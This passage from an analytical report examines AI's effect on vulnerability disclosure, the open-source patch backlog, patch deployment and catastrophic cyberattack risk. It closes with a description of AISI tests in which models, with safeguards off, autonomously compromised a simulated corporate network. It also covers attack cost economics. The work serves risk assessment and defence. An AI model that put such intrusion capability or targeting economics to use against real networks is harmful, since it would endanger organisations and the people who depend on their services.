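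Adding one to *N* before taking the logarithm can also mislead, because the average Chinese firm disclosed only 0.6 flaws a month. If AI had doubled disclosures everywhere, from 29 to 58 at a Glasswing firm and from 0.6 to 1.2 at a Chinese one, the formula would still show a relative gain of about 43% for the Glasswing firm. Poisson regression does not need the added one and gives an even larger increase of about 210%. But it gives more weight to the biggest firms, and Microsoft and Google account for about 70% of the extra flaws published by the summer.

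The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by only about 40% relative to those of the 26 large non-Chinese firms, which are a closer match, and the evidence for any rise is weaker. The main reason is probably that this comparison covers only April and May. The effect was also modest in those months in the comparison with Chinese firms, and it grew later. But Oracle, which was not a launch partner, went from 28 flaws a month before the launch to 719 between June and September. Public data do not show whether it gained access in June or used other models.

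**Chinese disclosure rules.** Chinese law requires companies to report flaws to a government ministry within two days and limits what they can share abroad. If China had tightened these rules in April 2026, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and the estimated effect of Mythos Preview would be too large, but there is little sign that this happened. After the launch, Chinese companies published 62 flaws a month in their own products, up from 46, and outside organisations published the same share of the total as before. However, one of these organisations, VulDB, issued far fewer identifiers for Chinese products from May to July, which may have inflated the estimate somewhat. Any flaws that the authorities kept out of every database would not appear in public data.

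Investigators are slow to detect attacks on Chinese firms' products. For flaws that attackers exploited, the first evidence of exploitation appears a median of 175 days after the flaw is published for Chinese firms, compared with the day of publication for Glasswing firms. A one-month window therefore misses most attacks on Chinese products. CISA lists 72% of the Glasswing firms' exploited flaws but only 6% of the Chinese firms'. The Chinese firms' pre-launch exploitation rate of 0.6% is also based on about five flaws, so one more detection would have raised it by a fifth. The large non-Chinese firms are a better comparison for exploitation because investigators detect attacks on their products about as quickly as attacks on Glasswing firms' products.

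### The backlog in open-source software

Anthropic also searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities itself and publishes a running count. Coopersmith's (2026) email, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, preserves some of the May figures, and the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026) gives the November figures.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
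| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic sent maintainers (the people who look after a project's code) more than six reports for every patch the maintainers released. Some of the reports that haven't led to a patch are wrong or describe problems the maintainers don't intend to fix, but the backlog of reports is clearly growing.

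Findings also wait in a queue before they are reported to maintainers. Six outside security firms check findings for Anthropic, and by November they had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009. Only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed bugs remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. Patch latency does not include the time a finding spends in this queue, during which the flaw is dangerous only if an attacker finds it independently.

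In May, Anthropic reported that high- and critical-severity bugs took an average of two weeks to patch. This average probably covers only bugs that maintainers had already patched, 75 of the 530 serious ones reported. The dashboard allows a rough check over a longer period. Even if all 629 patches known by November were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have patched only 39% of those flaws after more than five months. So the typical reported flaw, across all severities, probably takes far longer than two weeks to be patched. The true share patched could be somewhat higher, because later counts leave out duplicates and Anthropic misses some patches released without an advisory.

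Most of the delay comes from a shortage of people. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, paused its CVE work from 17 September to 6 October so its people could rest. Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the security work in that field. Despite the pause, September was the foundation's busiest month so far, with 34 published CVEs.

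Anthropic has responded by letting maintainers skip the human review. Its *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes an optional fast track that sends reports to enrolled projects as soon as a model produces them. This removes Anthropic's queue but leaves the checking to maintainers. The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, has published 34 such reports. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones, and had yet to assess the other nine.

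The large number of reports has also led to some flaws in curl becoming public before they are fixed. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). The time curl takes to fix these flaws therefore now adds to users' exposure.

### VulnCheck's case that the effect is overhyped

In July, Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, counted 126 published CVEs from Anthropic's 23,019 findings. Attackers had exploited one of those CVEs, and 14 (1.3%) of a wider set of 1,061 flaws found with AI. Garrity concluded that AI-assisted discovery was "overhyped relative to the evidence available today" and that its effect was "real but modest". By 9 November, the number of CVEs credited to Anthropic had risen to 442, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and two were known to have been exploited.

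The small number of exploited flaws is not enough to judge how useful the discoveries are. A dangerous flaw that AI finds and the maker fixes before any attacker learns of it will appear in the data as unexploited, but so will a flaw that no attacker would have wanted to use. Neither is evidence of what attackers could do with a similar model.

Garrity also notes that the 1.3% exploitation rate for AI-found flaws is close to the overall rate of 1.4% for the first half of 2026. But the 1.4% includes attacks on older flaws. A better comparison is Mosk's data, in which attackers exploited 1% of flaws within three months, although the AI-found flaws have been tracked for varying lengths of time. With only 14 exploited AI-found flaws, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%, so it is too early to say that attackers treat these flaws differently from others.

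The count of 442 also leaves out most of the flaws found through Project Glasswing, because it covers only those credited to Anthropic. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco usually publish the flaws they find in their own products under their own names. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, more than VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic in seven months.

VulnCheck reports that maintainers have fixed only 217 of 37,966 findings. KIberblick points out that the 217 come from a status field in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix. VulnCheck also reports only 15 new fixes since early September, but the dashboard's count rose by 208 over roughly the same period, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) had recorded in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

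The 37,966 candidates are also a poor denominator for the patch rate. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis as a candidate before anyone has checked it, and maintainers cannot fix findings they have not received. They have patched about 12% of the findings reported to them, compared with the 0.6% of all candidates that VulnCheck calculated.

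In Anthropic's ledger, a duplicate is a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck therefore also misreads the jump in duplicates from 2 to about 1,670 as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic delays reporting them. Garrity's September review is better evidence that outsiders find some of the same flaws, because it identified 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

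Among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated as of September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real applies only to the 17% that outside firms have reviewed, and it includes bugs that someone had already reported or that maintainers will not fix. A project may therefore have to read many reports that lead to no security fix.

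Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells the models, and VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities. KIberblick, which defends some of Anthropic's figures, runs its own small AI search for flaws. It says it checks each finding before reporting it, and that projects have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. This suggests that careful checking raises the share of reports that lead to fixes, but projects may also find 120 reports easier to handle than 5,000.

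VulnCheck is right that flaws in open-source software are being found much faster than they are fixed. But its figures leave out the companies where AI's measured effect is largest, so they do not show that AI has done little for defenders.

### What AI repair tools have achieved

AI can also write the fixes. A useful patch must remove the flaw, break nothing else and be acceptable to the code's maintainers. The available figures rarely cover all three requirements.

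The clearest test of whether AI can patch flaws correctly and quickly is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In the final, in August 2025, the teams' automated systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs, and patched 43 of them. DARPA reported that the systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and cost about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that had not been planted, and patched 11. The organisers had prepared the programs and tests, so the systems did not have to do some of the work that a maintainer normally would.

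Two companies report that open-source projects have accepted changes from their AI tools. In October 2025, Google DeepMind said that its CodeMender tool had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, with human researchers checking each patch first. The security firm AISLE says that 24 code changes in curl came from its AI platform in the months before early 2026, and that the platform also found five flaws that received CVEs. These numbers are small compared with the thousands of open reports, and neither company says how many proposed fixes maintainers rejected.

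The largest figure is for *Claude Security*, which customers used to patch over 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its launch. The tool scans a company's code and, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*, writes instructions for a targeted patch that the user can work through with Claude. Anthropic attributes the speed mainly to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually go through volunteers. Anthropic does not say how many of the patches were correct, how serious the flaws were or how long each fix took.

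Similarly, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla has paid staff, controls its code and can deliver updates directly to its users, which many open-source projects cannot do.

OpenAI launched a comparable tool, Aardvark, in late 2025, and Amazon and Microsoft use AI agents internally to find and repair flaws, according to TechInformed. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that a stronger model, Mythos 5, was available in Claude Security, along with a $35 million fund for open-source security. Availability and funding are weak evidence of how well the repairs work. A fair comparison would give similar flaws to teams with and without a repair tool, then record how long each team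 took, how many patches maintainers accepted and how many later needed correction.

### Whether fixes reach users sooner

None of these results measures how long users take to install patches. Mosk's data end when a software maker or a Linux distribution releases a fix, and Anthropic warns that its count of patched flaws does not mean users have installed the patches.

In May, Anthropic wrote that companies were rolling out patched software "much more quickly". It cited a Palo Alto Networks release with over five times the usual number of patches, Microsoft's statement that it expected its monthly releases to be larger, and Oracle finding and fixing flaws several times faster. These examples concern how many fixes companies produce, not how soon customers install them.

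More fixes do not always mean more work for administrators. Microsoft publishes most of its fixes once a month, so a machine may need only one update, whether that update contains 100 fixes or 600. But a larger update changes more code and may need more testing before an organisation installs it. For products whose fixes are released separately, each extra fix can add to the backlog that already slowed patching in 2025.

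Researchers could measure AI's effect on patch deployment by randomly assigning similar groups of machines within large organisations to AI-assisted or ordinary testing of updates. They would then compare the share of machines still unpatched after 7, 30 and 90 days, and the number of outages.

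## Judging what the figures say about catastrophic attacks

Most attacks on software flaws lead to thefts, ransom demands and repair bills that the victims survive. Whether faster exploitation also makes a catastrophe more likely depends on the definition of catastrophe. A workable one is an attack, or a campaign by one group, that costs at least $100 billion or cuts off power, water or hospital care for ten million people for a week.

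The $100 billion threshold is arbitrary, but past outbreaks give a sense of its size. In July 2001, Code Red, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy) gives an estimated cost of over $2.6 billion, including later strains. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) puts the damage from the 2017 NotPetya outbreak at more than $10 billion. Both figures are far below the threshold, so any forecast of a catastrophe has to extrapolate from smaller events.

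### What a catastrophe requires besides unpatched systems

A rough formula separates the conditions:

loss = *N* × *S* × *r* × *L*

*N* is the number of systems that share the flaw, and *S* is the share still unpatched when the attack starts. Attackers reach a share *r* of those unpatched systems before someone stops them. *L* is the average loss per compromised system, which depends on what the attackers do there and how long recovery takes.

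Suppose that a million systems share a flaw, half are unpatched, attackers reach 40% of those, and each compromised system costs $10,000. Attackers then compromise 200,000 systems, about as many as the WannaCry outbreak did in 2017, and the loss is $2 billion. If the attack comes before anyone has installed the fix, the loss doubles to $4 billion. If, in addition, nobody stops the attack and it reaches every system, the loss is $10 billion. A loss of $100 billion would require a more widespread flaw or more damage per system.

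Patch latency data measure only *S*, which can never exceed 100%. Internet scans give a partial count of *N*. The loss per system varies far more than *S* or *N*. Code Red cost roughly $7,000 per infected computer, though this is somewhat too high because the total includes later strains. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) report in *Cybersecurity Monday* that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance lost $6.34 billion in assets in autumn 2026. Ezra and Zhang write that the thieves got in through one engineer's laptop and did not need a new flaw.

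The formula also assumes that total losses are the sum of each victim's own losses. The total may grow faster than that when everyone else depends on the victims, since a power company's outage also stops its customers from working. One system at such a company can matter more than 100,000 office computers.

### Slammer, WannaCry and NotPetya

The table compares three well-known outbreaks with these conditions.

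| Condition | Slammer (2003) | WannaCry (2017) | NotPetya (2017) | In patch data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very many systems share the flaw | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Many are still unpatched | Yes, 185 days after the fix | Yes, 59 days after | Yes, 105 days after | Yes |
| Attack spreads reliably | Yes | Until the first evening | Yes | No |
| Payload does damage | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recovery is slow | No | For some victims | Yes | No |

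The Slammer worm, which attacked Microsoft's database software, appeared on 25 January 2003, six months after Microsoft released the fix on 24 July 2002 (Redmond Channel Partner, *SQL Slammer Hits Web Hard*, 2003). *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the worm doubled in size every 8.5 seconds at first and infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. No patching deadline helps at that speed, because only fixes that administrators had installed before the outbreak could protect anyone.

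The worm clogged networks, particularly in the United States and South Korea, but internet providers quickly blocked its traffic, and most IT teams had the problem largely under control by the end of the first day. It carried no destructive payload. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers who analysed it, told the San Diego Supercomputer Center that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines. Six months of patch latency therefore led to a short disruption, but could have led to something much worse with a different payload.

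WannaCry, which locked computers and demanded a ransom, struck on 12 May 2017. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other National Health Service (NHS) care, a figure the Office revised from 81 in April 2018. Some of these trusts were not infected but had turned off their systems as a precaution. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices, according to Digital Health's *NHS could have fended off Wannacry disruption says NAO report* (2017).

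These organisations had time to protect themselves. The NHS's IT agency had sent critical alerts about the patch in March and April, but the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether anyone had acted on them. The Herald reports that every affected NHS body was running an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows. Most used Windows 7, which Microsoft was still patching. The head of the National Audit Office called the attack relatively unsophisticated and said basic security practice could have prevented it.

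Time to exploit is a poor guide to the WannaCry outbreak. WannaCry used EternalBlue, a US National Security Agency exploit that leaked about a month after the flaw was fixed. If the agency had used it before the fix, a time-to-exploit series would record the flaw as a zero-day with a negative delay. Yet the mass outbreak came 59 days after the fix and hit organisations that had not installed it. The outbreak ended partly by luck, when a researcher activated a kill switch in the program the same evening.

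NotPetya used the same exploit on 27 June 2017, but unpatched systems explain less of its damage. It first reached many companies through a tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software. It also stole passwords from infected machines and used them to enter others on the same network, including patched ones.

In all three cases, the systems left unpatched for months mattered more than how soon anyone first used the flaw, but earlier attacks could still have been larger. On the illustrative curve used earlier, 16% of systems never get the fix and half of the rest get it within 43 days. That leaves 48% of systems open after 59 days, when WannaCry struck, and 20% after 185 days, when Slammer struck. On the day of the fix, about twice as many systems would have been open as when WannaCry struck, three times as many as for NotPetya and five times as many as for Slammer. Even if NotPetya's damage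 had tripled too, the total would have been about $30 billion, which is very serious but well below the threshold.

### Whether harm has risen with exploit speed

If faster exploitation causes more harm, more breaches should begin with an exploited flaw. The two best-known annual reports disagree about whether this has happened. The 2025 figures come from Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*

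| Share that began with an exploited flaw | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon, all breaches | 20% | 31% |
| Mandiant, investigations with a known way in | 33% | 32% |

Verizon's large increase is in a share of breaches, so it could mean that more breaches began with an exploited flaw or that fewer began in other ways. Suppose there were 1,000 breaches in the first year, 200 of which began with an exploited flaw. If the other 800 stayed constant, breaches through exploited flaws must have risen by about 80%, to 359, to make up 31% of the total, which would mean more harm overall. If breaches through exploited flaws stayed at 200, the others must have fallen by 44%, to 445, which would mean less harm overall.

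Mandiant's share hardly changed, even though its mean time to exploit fell from −1 day to an estimated −7 days over roughly the same period. Mandiant investigates a selected group of victims, many of which call it in after serious intrusions, so its share could stay flat while smaller firms suffer more attacks. The two reports also mostly describe 2024 and 2025, before the strongest AI models existed.

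Pesoli and colleagues point out that attackers switch between methods of breaking in. Stolen passwords, deceptive messages, insiders and compromised suppliers can all take less effort than a new exploit. If AI makes exploits easier to develop, some attackers may switch from stolen passwords to exploits against the same victims. The share of breaches that begin with an exploit would then rise in both reports with no increase in the number of breaches.

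In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still saw no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws. But the head of Britain's NCSC warned that incidents could rise within months.

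Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave attackers no new capabilities. The two November statements are compatible, because AI-assisted attacks can increase while the total stays the same if existing attackers adopt new tools. Investigators may also have become better at recognising when attackers use AI.

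None of these figures measures losses. The costs of Code Red, NotPetya and the Binance theft come from three separate events over 25 years, too few to show a trend. Insurance claims could provide a yearly series, but total payouts rise when more companies buy cover and fall when insurers exclude certain attacks. Analysts would need to compare losses per policy for similar companies under similar terms. On the available evidence, exploited flaws may account for a growing share of breaches, but total harm has not clearly risen as attackers have exploited flaws faster.

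### Organisations that were not worth attacking

Murphy and Stone argue that the usual debate about attack and defence overlooks most companies. They distinguish "leading-edge" organisations, which are willing and able to invest in security as threats change, from "trailing-edge" ones, which depend on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install fixes. In the British survey they cite, only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year.

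On their account, such companies have been fairly safe because attackers had better uses for their time. Before AI, a skilled person had to choose the target, adapt the exploit and move through the network. Suppose this work costs $20,000 and succeeds one time in five. The attacker then makes a profit on average only if each victim is worth more than $100,000. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000 and the success rate stays the same, that threshold falls to $5,000.

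Murphy and Stone expect AI to produce exploits sooner as well, so these companies would have to patch faster than today's leaders do. They doubt this will happen in time, because companies tend to raise security spending sharply only after an attack. A company also rarely pays for the harm a breach does to its customers, which gives it less reason to prevent one.

This is the most direct link between slow patching and harm from AI, and it doesn't depend on a falling mean time to exploit. But the large patching series can't test it well, because they draw on firms that scan their systems for flaws or have a credit rating, and a small firm with no security staff is unlikely to be among them.

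Ezra and Zhang add the qualification that small organisations used to be spared only hands-on attacks, in which a person explores the network, and not mass attacks such as worms. AI therefore exposes them to more hands-on attacks. The PaperCut campaign, which hit many schools, is an early example.

More attacks on small victims could be very costly without being catastrophic. At an average loss of $50,000, it would take two million victims to reach $100 billion. Murphy and Stone quote a more worrying observation from Lohn, that organisations with small security budgets often include providers of critical infrastructure. A water company with three IT staff may be as slow to patch as any other small firm, but its failure would affect everyone it supplies.

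### Outbreaks or collapse

Ezra and Zhang, writing for the venture capital firm a16z, expect outbreaks like those of 2003 and 2017 but do not think the power grid or the internet is about to fail. They argue that the difficulty of writing exploits limited attacks for twenty years, and that AI has made writing them easy while patching has not sped up. They consider the closest precedent to be the leak of EternalBlue, which suddenly made a powerful exploit freely available and was followed by WannaCry and NotPetya.

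They expect the worst effects on systems that nobody can update quickly and on the few targets where one break-in is worth billions. The supermarket refrigeration controllers attacked recently belong to the first group, because they no longer receive updates. Their weaknesses had been public for months before the attacks. The patch curve for such devices stays at 100% unpatched.

Part of their case against collapse is that earlier warnings proved wrong. Neither Metasploit, a free toolkit of exploits released in 2003, nor Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices launched in 2009, brought the disaster people had predicted. Even with Metasploit, someone still had to write each exploit, choose the victim and run the attack. Microsoft also stopped work on new Windows features for two months to improve security, then turned on a firewall by default. Meanwhile, criminals found they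 could earn more by keeping their access than by wrecking machines.

Ezra and Zhang concede that much of this no longer holds. AI agents are taking over the steps that people still had to do with Metasploit, and today's exposed systems come from thousands of suppliers, so no single company can protect most of them. The profit motive also restrains only criminals. NotPetya destroyed data, and an attacker who wants destruction has no reason to preserve anything. Two false alarms are therefore weak evidence against a collapse. The argument that outbreaks are more likely is still sound, because an outbreak needs fewer conditions to hold at once than a collapse does.

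The firm also has a commercial interest in the diagnosis. A sequel, *Defense in Depth, Rebuilt for Machine Speed* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), argues that faster patching will not close the gap and that the products that matter will protect unpatched systems. Its subtitle refers to six "opportunities". The historical cases support the general point, since isolating a machine protects it even without a patch, but they do not show which products would work.

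Others are more pessimistic. In *The Hackening*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a small conference in October 2026 where many participants expected the internet to become severely hostile within 6 to 12 months. Some advised people to prepare for interruptions to water, power and supplies. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. According to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*, experts expect attackers to benefit from automation for two to three years before defenders do.

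These are forecasts by informed people, and patch latency data can neither confirm nor refute them. An attack on infrastructure could be anything from a defaced website to a week without power. The forecasts would be easier to test if they included the service lost, the number of people affected and the length of the outage.

### Undiscovered flaws and autonomous intrusion

A catastrophe could also start with a flaw that has no fix yet, so patching speed would make no difference at first. In the most pessimistic version of this argument, AI finds such flaws, breaks into well-defended networks and operates inside them without human help.

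The best evidence on this comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports tests of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the network took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it had no weaknesses planted for the models to find.

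The network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. It has three separately managed groups of Windows systems, for office work, administration and research. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, but without a network password. To succeed, it had to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which gives control of the research systems.

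| Model | Successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. With twelve successes in twelve runs, the true success rate on this network is unlikely to be below about 74%, but that estimate does not extend to other networks. The figures for GPT-6 Astra leave out runs that did not finish, so its reported median time may be too short.

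The test differed from a real attack in several ways, and not all of them made it easier.

| Feature of the test | Difficulty compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Easier than with the public model |
| No security staff or AI responded to the intrusion | Easier |
| A Windows feature that protects stored logins was off | Easier |
| A router error let the models pose as machines inside the network | Easier |
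| Fixes were at least ten weeks out of date | Similar to many real networks |
| No real users, old software or cloud accounts | Unclear |
| No human guided the models | Harder |

The test network had no cloud services, which AISI calls unusual today. Real companies have old software and careless users, which give intruders more ways in, but their cloud services may have defences that the test lacked. The test network was also missing software fixes, which is realistic given how slowly many organisations patch. Repeating the test on an up-to-date copy of the network would show how far the models depended on flaws that software vendors had since fixed, and would indicate how much organisations could protect themselves against this kind of intruder by patching faster.

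AISI says the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that this rating applies when a model can find and exploit zero-days across many well-defended systems without help. A test on one simulated network cannot show that a model can do this across many systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers a wider range of real software and hardware. In that assessment, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the "Elite" category.

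An attacker could afford to repeat such intrusions, since 10,000 attempts at $168 each would cost about $1.7 million. But the attacker would need a comparable model without safeguards. Models with downloadable weights trailed closed ones by four to five months on cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, and at that rate would match GPT-6.2 Astra in spring 2027. The gap is wider on simulated networks, though, and AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

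The AISI result is strong evidence that AI can carry out a difficult intrusion without help, which removes one of the main limits on past attacks. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophic attacks, because the models obtained one password on a network that nobody was actively defending. They did not spread to thousands of other organisations, damage equipment or prevent anyone from recovering.

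### Data that would bear on catastrophe

Waiting for outcomes is a poor way to measure a rare risk. VulnCheck added 884 exploited flaws to its catalogue in 2025. At that pace, if about one in 9,000 exploited flaws leads to a loss on the scale of NotPetya, such losses happen about once a decade. If AI doubled that rate, there would still be a 41% chance of seeing at most one such loss in the next ten years. Analysts therefore need to measure the individual conditions that a catastrophe requires.

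| Data | What to record | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Patch curves for critical infrastructure | Share of systems unpatched after 7, 30, 90 and 365 days, including unsupported devices | Sector regulators |
| Systems sharing a flaw | Number of installations, and the services that depend on them | Software makers, scanning firms |
| Potential to spread | Whether an attack needs a password or a user's action, and how many systems it can reach from one machine | Security researchers |
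| Recovery time | Days until essential services work again, in exercises and real incidents | Operators, regulators |
| Losses per exploited flaw | Cost to victims and to those who depend on them | Insurers, government agencies |

The patch curves should weight each system by the number of people it serves. Suppose 95 of 100 water companies install a fix within a month, but the other five supply 40% of the population. An unweighted curve would show 5% of companies unpatched, while 40% of people depend on a vulnerable supplier. Regulators should also record which systems are isolated from the internet, because an unpatched controller is much less dangerous if attackers cannot reach it.

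Knowing how many systems share a flaw matters most when many organisations rely on one product, such as PHP. Software makers often know how many copies are in use, and regulators could require them to report that number confidentially when they release an urgent fix.

Data on losses is the hardest to collect, because victims conceal their losses and one incident often involves several flaws as well as stolen passwords. Insurers could record which flaws contributed to each claim and count losses over a fixed period, such as the two years after each flaw's first known use.
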